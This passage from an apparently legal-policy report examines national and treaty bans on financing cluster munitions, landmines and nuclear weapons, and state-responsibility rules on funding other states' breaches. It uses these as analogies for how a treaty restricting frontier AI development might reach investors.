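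The dual-use objection would come up at once in any law on AI, because almost everything a frontier developer buys, including chips and data centres, also has permitted uses, as do most of the models it sells.

Liechtenstein copied the Swiss scheme almost word for word. Under a customs treaty, Swiss law already governs the manufacture, trade and possession of cluster munitions there, but Liechtenstein put the financing ban into its own law on brokering war materiel. The German wording of its definitions of direct and indirect financing matches the Swiss text, and it likewise bans indirect financing only if it is intended to circumvent the ban on direct financing.

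The United Kingdom reached a similar position through a law that does not mention investment. The Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010 makes it an offence to assist, encourage or induce a prohibited act. While the bill was before Parliament in December 2009, the Foreign Office minister Chris Bryant said it would prohibit providing funds that contributed directly to manufacture. Indirect financing would remain lawful. The government promised to work with banks and campaigners on a voluntary code against indirect financing, and to consider legislation if necessary.

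A British bank can learn from Bryant's statement roughly what the government thought the offence covered, but the statement, unlike Switzerland's Article 8b, does not define direct financing. A British court would have to decide whether a general loan to a specialist manufacturer contributes directly to manufacture. Under Article 8b, the lender could point to a definition that concerns only the costs of the weapons.

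### New Zealand's KiwiSaver inquiry

New Zealand's Cluster Munitions Prohibition Act makes it an offence to provide or invest funds for developing or producing cluster munitions if the investor intends the funds to be used in this way or knows "that they are to be used" in this way. Knowledge is enough, so a fund manager who cares only about returns can commit the offence.

But the investor's intention or knowledge must concern how the money will be used. A manager may know that a company makes cluster munitions without knowing that a particular investment will pay for any. The Act defines funds as assets "of every kind", including shares and bonds, which covers what an investor might provide but does not help a prosecutor show where the money went.

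The law had its first serious test in August 2016, when journalists reported that funds in KiwiSaver, New Zealand's national retirement savings scheme, held shares in weapons makers. Private firms manage the scheme's savings, and people who do not choose a fund are assigned to a default provider. All nine default providers had direct or indirect investments in companies that made cluster bombs, landmines or nuclear weapons, according to RNZ's *No evidence of KiwiSaver offending, police say*.

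Some of the holdings were small. The NZ Herald reported that the provider Aon had put NZ$192,136 of clients' money into makers of cluster bombs. Another provider, AMP, said that its indirect exposure would fall to 0.006% by the end of October and that it would sell the rest by the end of the year.

Officials at first seemed to think the investments might be illegal. The NZ Herald reported the business ministry's legal advice as being that three Acts, on cluster munitions, landmines and nuclear weapons, applied to KiwiSaver investments. RNZ (2016) reported that the initial advice was only that the Acts might apply. The commerce minister, Paul Goldsmith, said it was a matter for the police, and Amnesty International filed a complaint with them. Only the cluster munitions law expressly mentioned investment. For landmines and nuclear weapons, the complaint had to rely on offences of aiding or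 assisting (RNZ, *Amnesty files police complaint over KiwiSaver investments*).

The police assessed the cluster munitions complaint with the regulator, the Financial Markets Authority, and announced on 8 September that they had found no evidence of an offence. New Zealand Police's *Police and FMA complete assessment* (2016) gives two reasons. Fund managers generally buy shares from other shareholders, so their money does not go to the companies that make the weapons. Fund managers also place money with managers overseas, who may do the trading themselves. The police added that there were "significant threshold issues" in establishing a breach, and that they would look at any new evidence.

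The first reason is the argument about second-hand shares, which a law enforcement agency accepted here even though the statute explicitly makes investment an offence. That argument would protect almost anyone who invests through a stock exchange. The second reason is less convincing, because a New Zealand fund that pays a foreign manager to invest its money has still invested it, and the Act applies to what New Zealand companies do abroad. Using an intermediary may make knowledge harder to prove, but it should not matter if the fund receives a list of its holdings.

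Neither reason would help a fund that bought new shares or bonds from a manufacturer. The law is strongest against such purchases, but it remains untested there because the police statement does not discuss them and no court considered the case.

The government did not change the law, and the responsible ministry had no plans to review the three Acts. James Shaw, co-leader of the Green Party, called the law "fuzzy" and open to interpretation (RNZ, 2016). All nine default providers announced that they were reviewing or selling the investments, and most had done so before the police reached a decision or soon afterwards. In March 2017 the regulator admonished four of them for not taking action, according to a blog post by Simplicity, a rival provider (*"Suspend default providers" who've failed to purge weapons investments from KiwiSaver*).

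### Enforcement in other countries

No financier is publicly known to have been prosecuted under any of these laws. The 2018 comparison by Stop Explosive Investments describes how each country enforces its ban and mentions no prosecutions or fines. Investors may be obeying the laws, or few people may be looking for violations, which several of the laws make hard to investigate.

Belgium's Act required the government to publish, within about a year, a list of the companies that investors had to avoid. More than ten years later, no minister had published it. Even without the list, a bank can break the law by financing a producer, but a prosecutor would first have to prove what the company makes, and the bank could say that nobody had warned it. Luxembourg announced an ethics commission to examine the state's own investments, but the commission still did not exist by 2018.

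Spain's 2015 law forbids financing cluster munitions and refers to the criminal code for punishment, but the code's provisions on these weapons do not mention financing. They punish assistance with three to five years in prison. A Spanish prosecutor might therefore have to argue that the financing was assistance, even though a ban on financing should make that argument unnecessary.

The Dutch system is the most practical. The financial markets regulator, the AFM, has worked with the industry on a regularly updated list of producers, and it opens an investigation if a financial firm invests in one of them. It can impose fines itself, without a criminal trial or proof of intent. Firms must also avoid producers that are not on the list. But the ban does not cover private individuals or the foreign subsidiaries of Dutch institutions, so an international group may be able to use a foreign subsidiary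 to hold investments that its Dutch parent must sell.

Swiss authorities carry out checks only when they have reason to suspect a breach, and would then start criminal proceedings. Because the Swiss ban covers so little, a suspicious investment is unlikely to come to light unless someone inside the bank reports that it was meant to evade the law.

### Whether the laws reduced investment

The best-known measure of investment in cluster munitions producers comes from reports by PAX, a Dutch group. It counted $27 billion from 151 financial institutions in 2014, $28 billion from 158 in 2016 and $31 billion from 166 in 2017. In 2018 it counted only 88 institutions, which had invested about $9 billion.

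The national bans cannot explain most of that fall. All but Italy's second law were in force by 2015, and the total kept rising for two more years. The larger change between 2017 and 2018 was that PAX removed two American manufacturers, Textron and Orbital ATK, from its list after they left the business. Large American funds held shares in these companies, and a fund that kept its Textron shares would have disappeared from the figures without selling anything. The totals also move with share prices, so they would not cleanly measure investors' decisions even if the list of companies stayed the same.

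The companies' departure matters more than the figures, because the campaign wanted producers to stop making the weapon. Textron announced in August 2016 that it would stop making its Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the last cluster munition still produced in the United States. It cited falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales. A few months earlier, the Obama administration had suspended deliveries of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia after reports that they had harmed civilians in Yemen. The United States has no financing ban, and most of Textron's capital did not come from countries that had one.

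ICBL-CMC's partial credit to investors and the statement by Singapore Technologies Engineering suggest that investors had some influence. But an investor may avoid a company because of a law, its own ethical policy, pressure from customers or fear of bad publicity, and a company that receives shareholder complaints seldom learns which of these prompted them.

Investors in treaty member countries accounted for only about 0.3% of the 2018 total, though most of those countries had no financing ban. If the statutes were the main reason investors stayed out, members without a statute should have accounted for a much larger share. Treaty membership, and the stigma the treaty attached to the weapon, probably kept out many investors who were not bound by any statute. The comparison is rough and the data are incomplete, so this is suggestive at best.

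There is better evidence for a modest effect on particular funds. AMP said in 2016 that it had spent the previous few years removing its exposure to cluster munitions "in accordance with its legal obligations". It was already selling before the police found the law too hard to apply to it. Compliance departments tend to avoid arguable breaches that carry a prison sentence, especially when the investment is a tiny part of the portfolio and costs almost nothing to give up.

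That last condition would not hold for frontier AI. A pension fund can sell its shares in cluster munitions makers without affecting its members' pensions. If a law required it to sell its shares in the largest technology companies, the cost could be substantial, and its lawyers would have a much stronger reason to look for an interpretation of the law that let it keep them.

### The EU's change from "controversial" to "prohibited" weapons

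The European Union has no general ban on investing in producers of cluster munitions, but its sustainable finance rules control which investments may carry certain labels. A 2020 regulation sets standards for two kinds of climate-related index, the Paris-aligned and Climate Transition benchmarks, and excludes any company involved in "controversial weapons" from both.

In August 2025 the Commission replaced that term with "prohibited weapons", as part of a package to help European defence companies raise money. The old definition left too much uncertainty, according to the Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1818* (2025). The new definition covers anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons. A weapon qualifies only if a treaty expressly prohibits its use, possession, development, transfer, manufacture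 and stockpiling, and a majority of EU countries have joined that treaty. Cluster munitions qualify because 19 of the 27 member states are still parties to the treaty banning them, even after Lithuania withdrew.

Three governments commented on the scope, and some of their suggestions would have widened it. The Commission refused to widen it, saying that the treaties in question either banned only the use of a weapon or preserved the rights of nuclear states, and that it wanted a definition with a clear legal basis. *„Sustainable“ Investments Financing Depleted Uranium Weapons in Ukraine* (2026), from the anti-uranium-weapons campaign ICBUW, criticizes the list for leaving out nuclear weapons and depleted uranium. It also reports that the European Parliament approved the change in November 2025 over the objections of the Left, Socialists and Greens.

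The change took effect on 19 January 2026, and on 30 June for benchmarks that already existed. It also affects funds outside the two benchmarks. Elvinger Hoss' *Sustainable finance update (asset management)* (2026) explains that, under guidelines from the EU's markets regulator, a fund with a sustainability term in its name must exclude the same companies. A fund with no such name or label may still hold producers of cluster munitions, unless national law forbids it. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the application of the sustainable finance framework* (2025) states that the framework does not limit financing for any sector, though investors covered by its disclosure rules must report their exposure to the four kinds of weapon.

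The Belgian and Dutch exemptions let an index fund invest in a producer of cluster munitions because the index includes it. The EU rule instead requires the index's administrator to remove the producer, and the funds that track the index then sell its shares. Nobody has to establish what the funds knew or whether buying second-hand shares helps a manufacturer. The same method could apply to a pension fund that holds an AI developer only through an index. Under the EU's present test, however, a treaty would first have to expressly prohibit the developer's activity, and at least 14 member states would have to join it.

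## How the landmine and nuclear weapon treaties treat financing

The Mine Ban Treaty, signed in Ottawa in December 1997, has almost the same assistance clause as the 2008 cluster munitions convention. Members of the mine treaty promise never to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what it prohibits, which includes making, stockpiling, transferring and using anti-personnel mines. The clause in the later convention differs only in leaving out "in any way". Like that convention, the mine treaty does not define "assist" or mention money.

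### How members of the Mine Ban Treaty understood "assist"

Most of the early debate, like the later debate in Dublin, was about whether members' troops could fight alongside those of the United States, which did not join the treaty. Australia was unusually precise when it ratified in 1999, declaring that it would read "assist" as actual and direct physical participation in a prohibited activity. Lending money or buying shares is not physical participation in making mines, so this reading would excuse nearly every funder.

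Australia also defined "induce" as using threats or incentives to get someone to carry out a prohibited activity. A bank that offered a manufacturer cheap credit on condition that it open a landmine production line might be inducing production under that definition, even though it would not be assisting it.

Norway read the clause much more broadly and applied it to its own investments. Its Petroleum Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue, held shares in Singapore Technologies Engineering, a listed company whose subsidiary made anti-personnel mines. A commission of lawyers advising the government on the fund concluded that the holding could breach Norway's obligations under the assistance clause, and the finance ministry excluded the company from the fund in April 2002. The fund was an ordinary shareholder with no say in what the factories made, so if the commission was right, a state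 can assist production merely by owning part of the producer.

The commission said only that the holding could be a breach, and selling a small stake let the government avoid settling the question at little financial cost. The decision applied only to the state's own fund, so private Norwegian investors could keep buying the same shares. Even so, a member government had accepted that the word "assist" might cover share ownership and had acted on that reading six years before the negotiations in Dublin.

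### How the Belgian and Italian laws came to cover mines

Belgium banned anti-personnel mines in 1995, before the landmine treaty existed, and cluster munitions in 2006. Parliament then added the financing ban to Article 8 of Belgium's general arms Act, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *States banning investments in cluster munitions*. The Act already covered both weapons, and the financing ban names both.

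Italy's 2011 law covered only cluster munitions. A separate bill that went to the Senate in May 2010 would have banned financing the production, sale or possession of mines as well. Italy's law of December 2021 covers manufacturers of mines or cluster munitions. Stop Explosive Investments records that Ireland's restriction on investing public money also applies to both weapons.

The Dutch and Luxembourg bans apply only to cluster munitions. A Dutch bank may therefore lend to a company that makes anti-personnel mines, although the Netherlands has promised not to assist the production of either weapon. The difference probably arose because campaigners were asking for laws about cluster munitions when these parliaments acted. It cannot be explained by the wording of the two treaties, since the mine treaty's clause is, if anything, slightly broader.

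### Five countries leave the Mine Ban Treaty

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Each had given the six months' notice required by Article 20, which delays withdrawal further if the country is at war. All five border Russia, and their governments argued that they might need mines to stop an invasion.

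Officials in Finland and Lithuania said in July 2025 that they expected landmine production to begin in 2026, and Poland announced in December 2025 that it would resume production.

The withdrawals change nothing for funders in the countries that remain, as was the case when Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention. Belgium's statute covers companies "under the law of another country", so a general loan from a Belgian bank to a Polish mine manufacturer would be a crime in Belgium, even though the two countries are allies and production is lawful in Poland. Norway's fund would face the same question about a Finnish manufacturer that it faced about the Singaporean one, because Norway remains in the treaty.

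Mines also remain "prohibited weapons" under the European Union's sustainable finance rules, which require a majority of member states to belong to the treaty banning the weapon. All 27 belonged to the Mine Ban Treaty before the withdrawals, and 22 still do. The administrator of a Paris-aligned index would therefore have to exclude a Finnish company that made mines.

These rules may seldom affect investors, because much of the money will come from governments. Belma, the company best placed to make Poland's mines, belongs to a state-owned arms group, so outsiders cannot buy its shares on an exchange. They can buy Polish government bonds, which help fund everything the Polish state does, but Belgium's ban does not cover these bonds because the manufacturer does not issue them. A ban on financing companies would have the same gap if a country left an AI treaty and built a prohibited system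 in a state laboratory.

### The proposals to name financing in the nuclear ban treaty

The drafters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons discussed finance, unlike the negotiators in Dublin. The treaty, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017, prohibits developing, testing, making, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons.

In a UN working group before the 2017 conference, five Pacific island states (Fiji, Nauru, Palau, Samoa and Tuvalu) had proposed naming financing explicitly in a ban. According to a working paper for the conference, published by ICAN France, supporters of a ban had apparently not objected. The paper argued that without a ban on financing, members could go on supporting the production of nuclear weapons and profit from it. PAX's *Banning investment* (2017) also called for an explicit ban on investing in the producers, but said its main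 benefit would be to spell out a growing understanding that financing already counts as assistance.

At the first session, in March, several delegations listed financing among the acts that the treaty should prohibit, but the May draft omitted it. Arms Control Today's *Ban Talks Advance With Treaty Draft* reports that financing, transit and the threat of use were contested and that the drafters set them aside for further negotiation, so the omission was not a rejection. The draft had a clause on assistance, followed by one that forbade members to "seek or receive any assistance" with prohibited activities (United Nations, 2017). If money is assistance, a member that asked a foreign lender to pay for a weapons programme would breach the second clause.

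Delegations argued about financing again in mid-June. In statements from both sessions collected by Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign that tracks investment in nuclear weapons producers, fourteen states and the Caribbean Community asked for the treaty to mention financing explicitly. The states included Cuba, Ecuador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Iran, Nigeria, Peru, the Philippines and Thailand.

Indonesia proposed adding "finance" to the assistance clause because it worried about money for the nuclear programmes of non-state actors. Kazakhstan wanted a separate ban on funding nuclear weapons research, with an exception for disarmament. Nigeria and Timor-Leste wanted the prohibitions to bind private persons as well as states. Peru's proposal was the most far-reaching for banks, because it concerned financial services to companies that help make key components.

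Other states thought the addition was unnecessary. Mexico said the ban on assistance already dealt with financing, and Mozambique said a treaty could not spell everything out. South Africa, which had listed financing in March, said in June that the text covered it implicitly and that any state "that knowingly engages" in it would breach the treaty. Bangladesh thought "in any way" made the clause broad enough and asked the other states to reconsider.

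Austria gave a different reason for keeping the word out. It agreed that a government would be assisting if it lent another country money to develop nuclear weapons. But it warned that a separate ban on financing would raise questions about Austrian banks, such as one that lent to a company making some nuclear weapon parts among other products. Sweden said it largely shared this view, and Mozambique also supported it.

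If "assist" already covered a bank's loan to a manufacturer of parts, naming finance would have created no new problem for the bank, and Austria's objection would not make sense. Austria seems to have thought that the clause clearly covered a state's funding of another state's programme but did not clearly cover commercial lending.

Most of the other states that called the addition unnecessary also spoke about financing by governments. South Africa referred to states that knowingly engage in financing. Ireland said that finance was assistance "when done by or on behalf of the State", a position that had affected how it invested public money. Mexico, in a short statement, did not specify whose money it meant.

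Article 1(1)(e) of the final nuclear weapons ban treaty forbids members to assist, encourage or induce anyone "in any way" to engage in a prohibited activity, and does not mention finance. The negotiating record is good evidence that a state's own funding of a nuclear weapons programme is prohibited assistance, but much weaker evidence that a private bank's loan to a large company is. Article 5 requires members to suppress prohibited activities by people under their jurisdiction, but this duty covers bankers only if what they do counts as assistance.

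### What members have done since

Campaigners kept arguing for the broader reading after the treaty was adopted. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Building on the ban* (2017) cites three precedents for treating finance as assistance: the cluster munitions convention, the treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones, and the international convention against financing terrorism.

The terrorism convention gives little support to the argument that "assist" covers financing, because it makes financing an offence in its own right and its drafters did not rely on that word. The South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty forbids its members to assist the manufacture of nuclear devices but does not mention finance, so it leaves open whether financing counts as assistance.

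Some investors have argued that they should be barred from financing nuclear weapons. ICAN's *Investor Statement*, prepared for the first meeting of the treaty's members in 2022, says that it would be illogical to ban production while allowing the financing that makes it possible. It also argues that the missile is a key component of a nuclear weapon, which would extend the ban to many companies beyond those that make warheads. The statement is evidence that such a rule would be workable for at least some investors. But investors are not parties to the treaty, and their opinion does not count as state practice under the Vienna Convention.

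National laws have not settled whether financing counts as assistance. Ireland passed an Act in 2019 that makes the nuclear ban treaty's prohibitions, including assistance, criminal offences, but a prosecutor would still have to persuade a court that a loan or a share purchase was assistance. The Swiss War Materiel Act explicitly bans direct financing of nuclear weapons, mines and cluster munitions. However, Switzerland has not joined the nuclear ban treaty, so it cannot have passed the law to comply with that treaty.

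The treaty's first Review Conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. It adopted a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Published accounts of the declaration do not suggest that members agreed on what "assist" means for investors.

Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration rejects nuclear deterrence, expresses alarm at the modernization of arsenals and calls on other states to join the treaty. According to a fuller summary by 洞口 (2026), *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに*, it also asks nuclear-armed states to keep humans, not AI, in control of any decision to use the weapons. Neither article mentions investment in nuclear weapons producers.

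The conference discussed money for victims, and members set up a special committee to work out how a trust fund could help people harmed by nuclear weapons and tests and pay for cleaning up contaminated land. Members will next meet in November 2028, with Indonesia presiding, as 洞口 reports. In 2017, Indonesia was among the states that wanted the treaty to mention financing explicitly, though nothing suggests it plans to reopen the subject.

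### Resolution 1540 names both assistance and finance

The UN Security Council had already mentioned financing explicitly in Resolution 1540, which it adopted in April 2004. The resolution requires every state to pass laws that stop non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also prohibit attempts to "participate in them as an accomplice, assist or finance them". The resolution binds all UN members, including the nuclear-armed states that reject the 2017 treaty.

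The resolution, however, covers a much narrower group of recipients. It applies only to non-state actors, defined as people or entities "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Lockheed Martin, an American arms company, builds Trident nuclear missiles under contracts with the US government, so the resolution does not require anyone to stop financing the company. The Council was targeting funders such as a bank that finances a private network selling parts for a secret bomb programme.

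A resolution with the same structure could cover a private AI developer that trained a prohibited system without its government's permission, and nobody would have to prove that its investors had "assisted" it. The resolution would not cover the developer or its funders if the government had authorized the work. The United States and China, where the leading developers are based, could each veto it.

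### What it means when a treaty does not mention finance

A lawyer for an investor could use Resolution 1540 to argue that drafters name finance when they want to cover it. Interpreters normally assume that every word in a legal text adds meaning, and if "assist" already included financing, the Security Council had no need to add "or finance". The lawyer could also point out that the states at the 2017 conference left financing out of the treaty text after more than a dozen delegations had asked for it to be included.

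By the same reasoning, assisting would not cover acting as an accomplice, because the same sentence of Resolution 1540 also lists participating "as an accomplice", which overlaps with assisting at least as much as financing does. Drafters often list overlapping words to avoid leaving gaps. The Council also had reason to be explicit because it was telling parliaments what to put in their criminal codes, and a vague offence may fail in court. Several states left an explicit mention of financing out of the 2017 treaty because they thought the treaty already covered it, so the omission hardly shows that they meant to permit it.

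Austria and Peru both thought that naming finance would make a practical difference. Austria opposed the word because of what it might do to banks, and Peru wanted it partly because it would cover services to companies that make components. The working paper's warning about a loophole also presupposes that "assist" might not cover financing. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Harvard and Human Rights Watch, told an event during the talks that she preferred an explicit prohibition, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb. Campaigners would prefer the opposite inference, that drafters name finance only for clarity and lose nothing by leaving it out. Mexico's statement and PAX's description of the main benefit of an explicit ban support that reading.

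Neither inference works as a general rule, because the answer depends on the kind of financing. When a government pays for another government's bomb, an explicit mention of finance only makes the ban clearer, and nobody at the 2017 conference is on record as disagreeing. For a commercial loan or a share purchase, an explicit mention could decide whether the funder is liable at all. An AI treaty that copied Article 1(1)(e) would leave most venture funds, banks and pension funds with a good argument that it did not cover them. If its drafters wanted to include private investors, they would have to say so and decide how to treat companies that also have other business.

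### Why nuclear weapons are the closest comparison

Nuclear weapons resemble frontier AI more closely than mines or cluster munitions do, mainly because of who has joined the nuclear ban treaty. nuclear-news' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026) reports that the treaty has 75 members and 26 further signatories. According to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), none of the nine nuclear-armed states have joined, nor have NATO's members, Japan, South Korea or Australia. The companies that make the weapons, most of their largest shareholders, and the stock exchanges in New York, London, Paris and Tokyo are therefore outside the treaty. A treaty against frontier AI that the United States and China refused to join would begin in much the same position.

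Such a treaty could still affect some investors. CPNN's *UN nuclear ban treaty negotiations* notes that many states without nuclear weapons invest public money in the companies that make them, and let their banks do the same. It suggests that the industry's economics could change radically if every state that joined the treaty withdrew this money. Such a change is unlikely while the main financial centres stay outside the treaty, because American funds can buy whatever shares Irish or Austrian pension funds sell.

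The comparison is closer still because some nuclear weapon producers, like some frontier AI developers, earn most of their revenue from other business. Airbus earns most of its revenue from airliners, but it also owns half of ArianeGroup, which builds civilian space rockets and the missiles for France's nuclear submarines. A bank that lends to Airbus for general purposes is in roughly the position that worried Austria in 2017. A lender to Alphabet would be in a similar position under an AI treaty, because Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising but also develops frontier models through its subsidiary Google.

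Governments may hesitate to make investors give up companies of this size. Norway did exclude Boeing and several other large companies from its state fund in 2006 for helping to make nuclear weapons, but it did so under ethical guidelines. No nuclear treaty then had an assistance clause like the Mine Ban Treaty's, and Norway has not joined the later one that does.

Nuclear weapons and frontier AI are funded differently, which weakens the comparison. Governments buy nuclear weapons and pay the manufacturers under long contracts, so the programmes depend little on new share issues. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on investors for much of the money they spend on computing power. A financing ban in those investors' countries could therefore slow an AI developer far more than divestment has slowed any nuclear weapons programme.

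## When one state funds another state's breach of international law

A government can be responsible for funding another government's wrongdoing even if no treaty clause mentions assistance. The rule is part of the general law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in articles in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, treated Article 16, on aid and assistance, as customary law. Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

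### How Article 16 works

Article 16 makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and if the act would also be wrongful had the aiding state committed it. The International Law Commission's commentary on the articles gives "financing the activity in question" as an example of aid, so there is no need to argue over dictionary definitions, as happened with the cluster munitions treaty.

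The aid must go to a state, and that state must break international law. A private AI developer's conduct would count only if the developer were acting for its government, and government money alone does not prove that. In 1986 Nicaragua argued before the ICJ that the United States was responsible for everything done by the contras, rebels it armed and paid. The court disagreed "despite the heavy subsidies", because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed abuses. It held the United States responsible only for its own support of the contras. By the same test, a laboratory that depends on state grants but decides for itself what to train remains a private actor.

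The law is less clear about what the funder must know or want. The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but according to the International Law Commission's commentary, the officials who give the aid must also have intended it to facilitate the wrongful act. Suppose a government lends its neighbour $5 billion for a computing centre, knowing that the neighbour will use it to train a system that a treaty forbids both of them to build. If the lender wants only interest payments and good relations, it is responsible under the text but perhaps not under the commentary.

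The Nuhanovic Foundation's summary of a Chatham House paper (Moynihan, 2016) calls the required degree of knowledge or intent a "difficult issue". The paper mentions states that opened their airspace for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and states that helped with American drone strikes. Such governments usually want to please an ally and don't specifically want the law to be broken, so a strict purpose standard would excuse most of them. A sensible middle position is that a state intends a result if it is practically certain that its aid will bring it about. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) would also cover a state that "should have known". That is hard to reconcile with the commentary, under which a state that gives financial aid does not normally bear the risk that the recipient will misuse it.

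The aid must also contribute to the wrongful act, though it need not be essential. The International Law Commission considers it sufficient if the aid "contributed significantly". But the commentary also says that assistance may have contributed to the injury "only to a minor degree, if at all", which leaves the threshold uncertain. If the act would clearly have happened anyway, the helper does not have to compensate for the act itself. Arguing that money is interchangeable could therefore mainly help a lender reduce the compensation it owes. It might defeat the claim altogether if the loan was for the borrower's general budget, because the aid must be clearly linked to the wrongful conduct.

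Governments mostly make such accusations through diplomatic channels. In 1984 Iran protested that British financial and military aid, which it said included chemical weapons, was helping Iraq to commit aggression. Britain denied supplying chemical weapons. In 1986 Libya blamed Britain for letting American aircraft bomb Tripoli from British bases, and Britain defended the raid as lawful self-defence. Britain did not argue in either case that a state may freely help another to break the law.

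### Why a state outside an AI treaty would escape

The last condition, that the act would be unlawful if the assisting state did it, matters most for AI. A treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. The International Law Commission therefore limits Article 16 to breaches of obligations that also bind the assisting state.

Suppose Canada joined a treaty against training superintelligence, and a Canadian government laboratory then broke the treaty using a loan from a Gulf state that had not joined. Canada would be in breach, but the Gulf state would not, even if it knew what the loan was for and wanted the project to succeed, because it had never promised not to train such a system.

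If the Gulf state built the system and Canada lent the money, Article 16 would not apply either, since the builder would have broken no obligation. An assistance clause like the one in the cluster munitions convention would fill this gap for Canada, because it covers help to "anyone". Article 16 adds little to an AI treaty with such a clause. It would be useful mainly where both governments had joined a treaty that did not mention assistance.

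The position would change if a ban on some kind of AI development became customary law. States would have to follow the ban widely and treat it as legally required, which is hard to imagine while the countries with the leading developers reject it. Even then, under Article 13, a state breaches an obligation only if it is bound by it when it acts. The commentary gives the example of a nineteenth-century umpire who found against Britain for seizing American slave ships while international law still permitted the slave trade, but not for later seizures. A government that lent money for a data centre before a ban took effect would probably not have breached international law, but paying out more of the same loan afterwards might be a breach.

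### Serbia's money and the Srebrenica genocide

The ICJ's fullest discussion of state complicity concerns a state that funded the perpetrators of a genocide. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The government in Belgrade had for years given these forces money, weapons and supplies, and had paid some of their officers. Bosnia and Herzegovina sued under the Genocide Convention, which prohibits both genocide and complicity in it.

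The court had little doubt that the killers had used resources that came partly from Belgrade, but it did not find Serbia complicit. An accomplice must at least know that the perpetrators intend to destroy a protected group, and the evidence did not prove that Belgrade was clearly aware of a genocide when it supplied the aid. The aid had begun long before the killings at Srebrenica, and the Bosnian Serb leadership decided to kill the men there only shortly before doing so. The Bosnian Serb forces were not a recognised state, so Article 16 did not strictly apply, but the court saw no reason to treat complicity under the convention very differently.

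This rule would favour funders of AI. A government might fund a foreign AI programme for five years and learn only in the last month that the programme had started work on a prohibited system. Its earlier payments would not make it complicit, however much they had helped.

The ICJ (2007) also found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide. That duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, and it requires the state to use whatever influence it has. Serbia had a great deal of influence over the Bosnian Serbs because it had long supported them. A funder can therefore breach a duty to prevent without knowing enough to be an accomplice. But this duty comes from the Genocide Convention, so an AI treaty would need to include its own. Even then, a claimant might receive no compensation. The court awarded none for the failure to prevent because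 Bosnia had not shown that Serbian efforts would have stopped the killing.

### Nicaragua's case against Germany

Nicaragua is now asking the ICJ to apply similar rules to Germany as a supplier of weapons. In its application, filed on 1 March 2024, Nicaragua accuses Germany of failing to prevent genocide in Gaza and of contributing to it. Opinio Juris' *Corroded Monetary Gold (Part II)* (2024) quotes Nicaragua's complaint about Germany's "political, financial, and military support to Israel". Israel rejects the accusation of genocide, and Germany denies breaching its obligations.

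In April 2024 the court refused, by fifteen votes to one, to order emergency measures, but it reminded all states of their duties when they transfer arms to parties in a conflict. Germany then filed objections to the court's jurisdiction on 21 October 2025, the last permitted day, which automatically suspended the rest of the case, according to Talmon (2025), in *Nicaragua v. Germany*. The court heard argument on the objections in September 2026, finishing on the 10th, according to McIntyre (2026), in *Schrödinger’s Breach*. It had not ruled by early December. Van den Berg (2026), in *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case*, reported that a ruling was due before the end of the year, whereas Talmon had predicted the first half of 2027. If the case survives, Talmon expects no final judgment before about 2030.

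Some of Germany's objections are procedural. It argues that the court needs an existing "dispute" between the two states (JURIST, *Germany denies breaching international obligations by supplying weapons to Israel*, 2026) and that Nicaragua skipped steps it should have taken before suing.

The objection with the widest consequences for funders is that Israel is not a party to the case. Under the Monetary Gold principle, named after a 1954 case about gold that German forces had taken from Rome, the ICJ will not decide a claim if it must first rule on the conduct of a state that has not consented to the proceedings. Longobardo (2026), in *Symposium on Jurisdiction, Responsibility, and Temporality*, examines whether the principle blocks Nicaragua's claim. The International Law Commission foresaw this difficulty in 2001, because a state can be responsible for assistance only if the state it helped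 did wrong, and a court that cannot judge the recipient may be unable to judge the helper. The Commission added that the principle would not stop every case. Nicaragua cannot easily avoid it by relying on the duty to prevent genocide, since the ICJ held in 2007 that a state breaches that duty only if genocide takes place.

The same obstacle could protect the funder of a prohibited AI programme. If Japan sued South Korea for financing a forbidden Chinese project, the court might have to find that China had broken the treaty, and China could block this by refusing to take part. Drafters could largely solve the problem by making every member accept the court's jurisdiction when it joins, though they would have to persuade states to join on those terms.

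### The duty to prevent some investment in the occupied Palestinian territory

In a July 2024 advisory opinion, the ICJ concluded that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory is unlawful. It said that no other state may help maintain the resulting situation. States must also avoid economic dealings with Israel over the territory that may entrench its presence there, and "take steps to prevent trade or investment relations that assist in the maintenance" of the illegal situation.

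The duty applies to investment that helps to maintain the situation, such as money for building settlements, but not to all investment in Israel. The duty to "take steps to prevent" such investment covers private money as well as a government's own, because private companies make most of these investments. The court did not specify the steps, so a government has considerable freedom to choose between a statute, a licensing system and perhaps even firm advice to companies. Advisory opinions are not binding in themselves, although the rules they describe may be.

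The best-known responses concern goods. Ireland published the outline of a bill on goods from Israeli settlements in June 2025. Slovenia banned imports from the settlements that August, and Spain did the same in September and also imposed an arms embargo. Norway's response was closer to the court's point about investment. The ethics council that advises its state fund tightened its approach after the opinion, and in December 2024 the fund sold its shares in Bezeq, an Israeli telecommunications company that serves settlements in the West Bank. The fund made the sale under its ethical guidelines, which it had also used to exclude makers of nuclear weapons.

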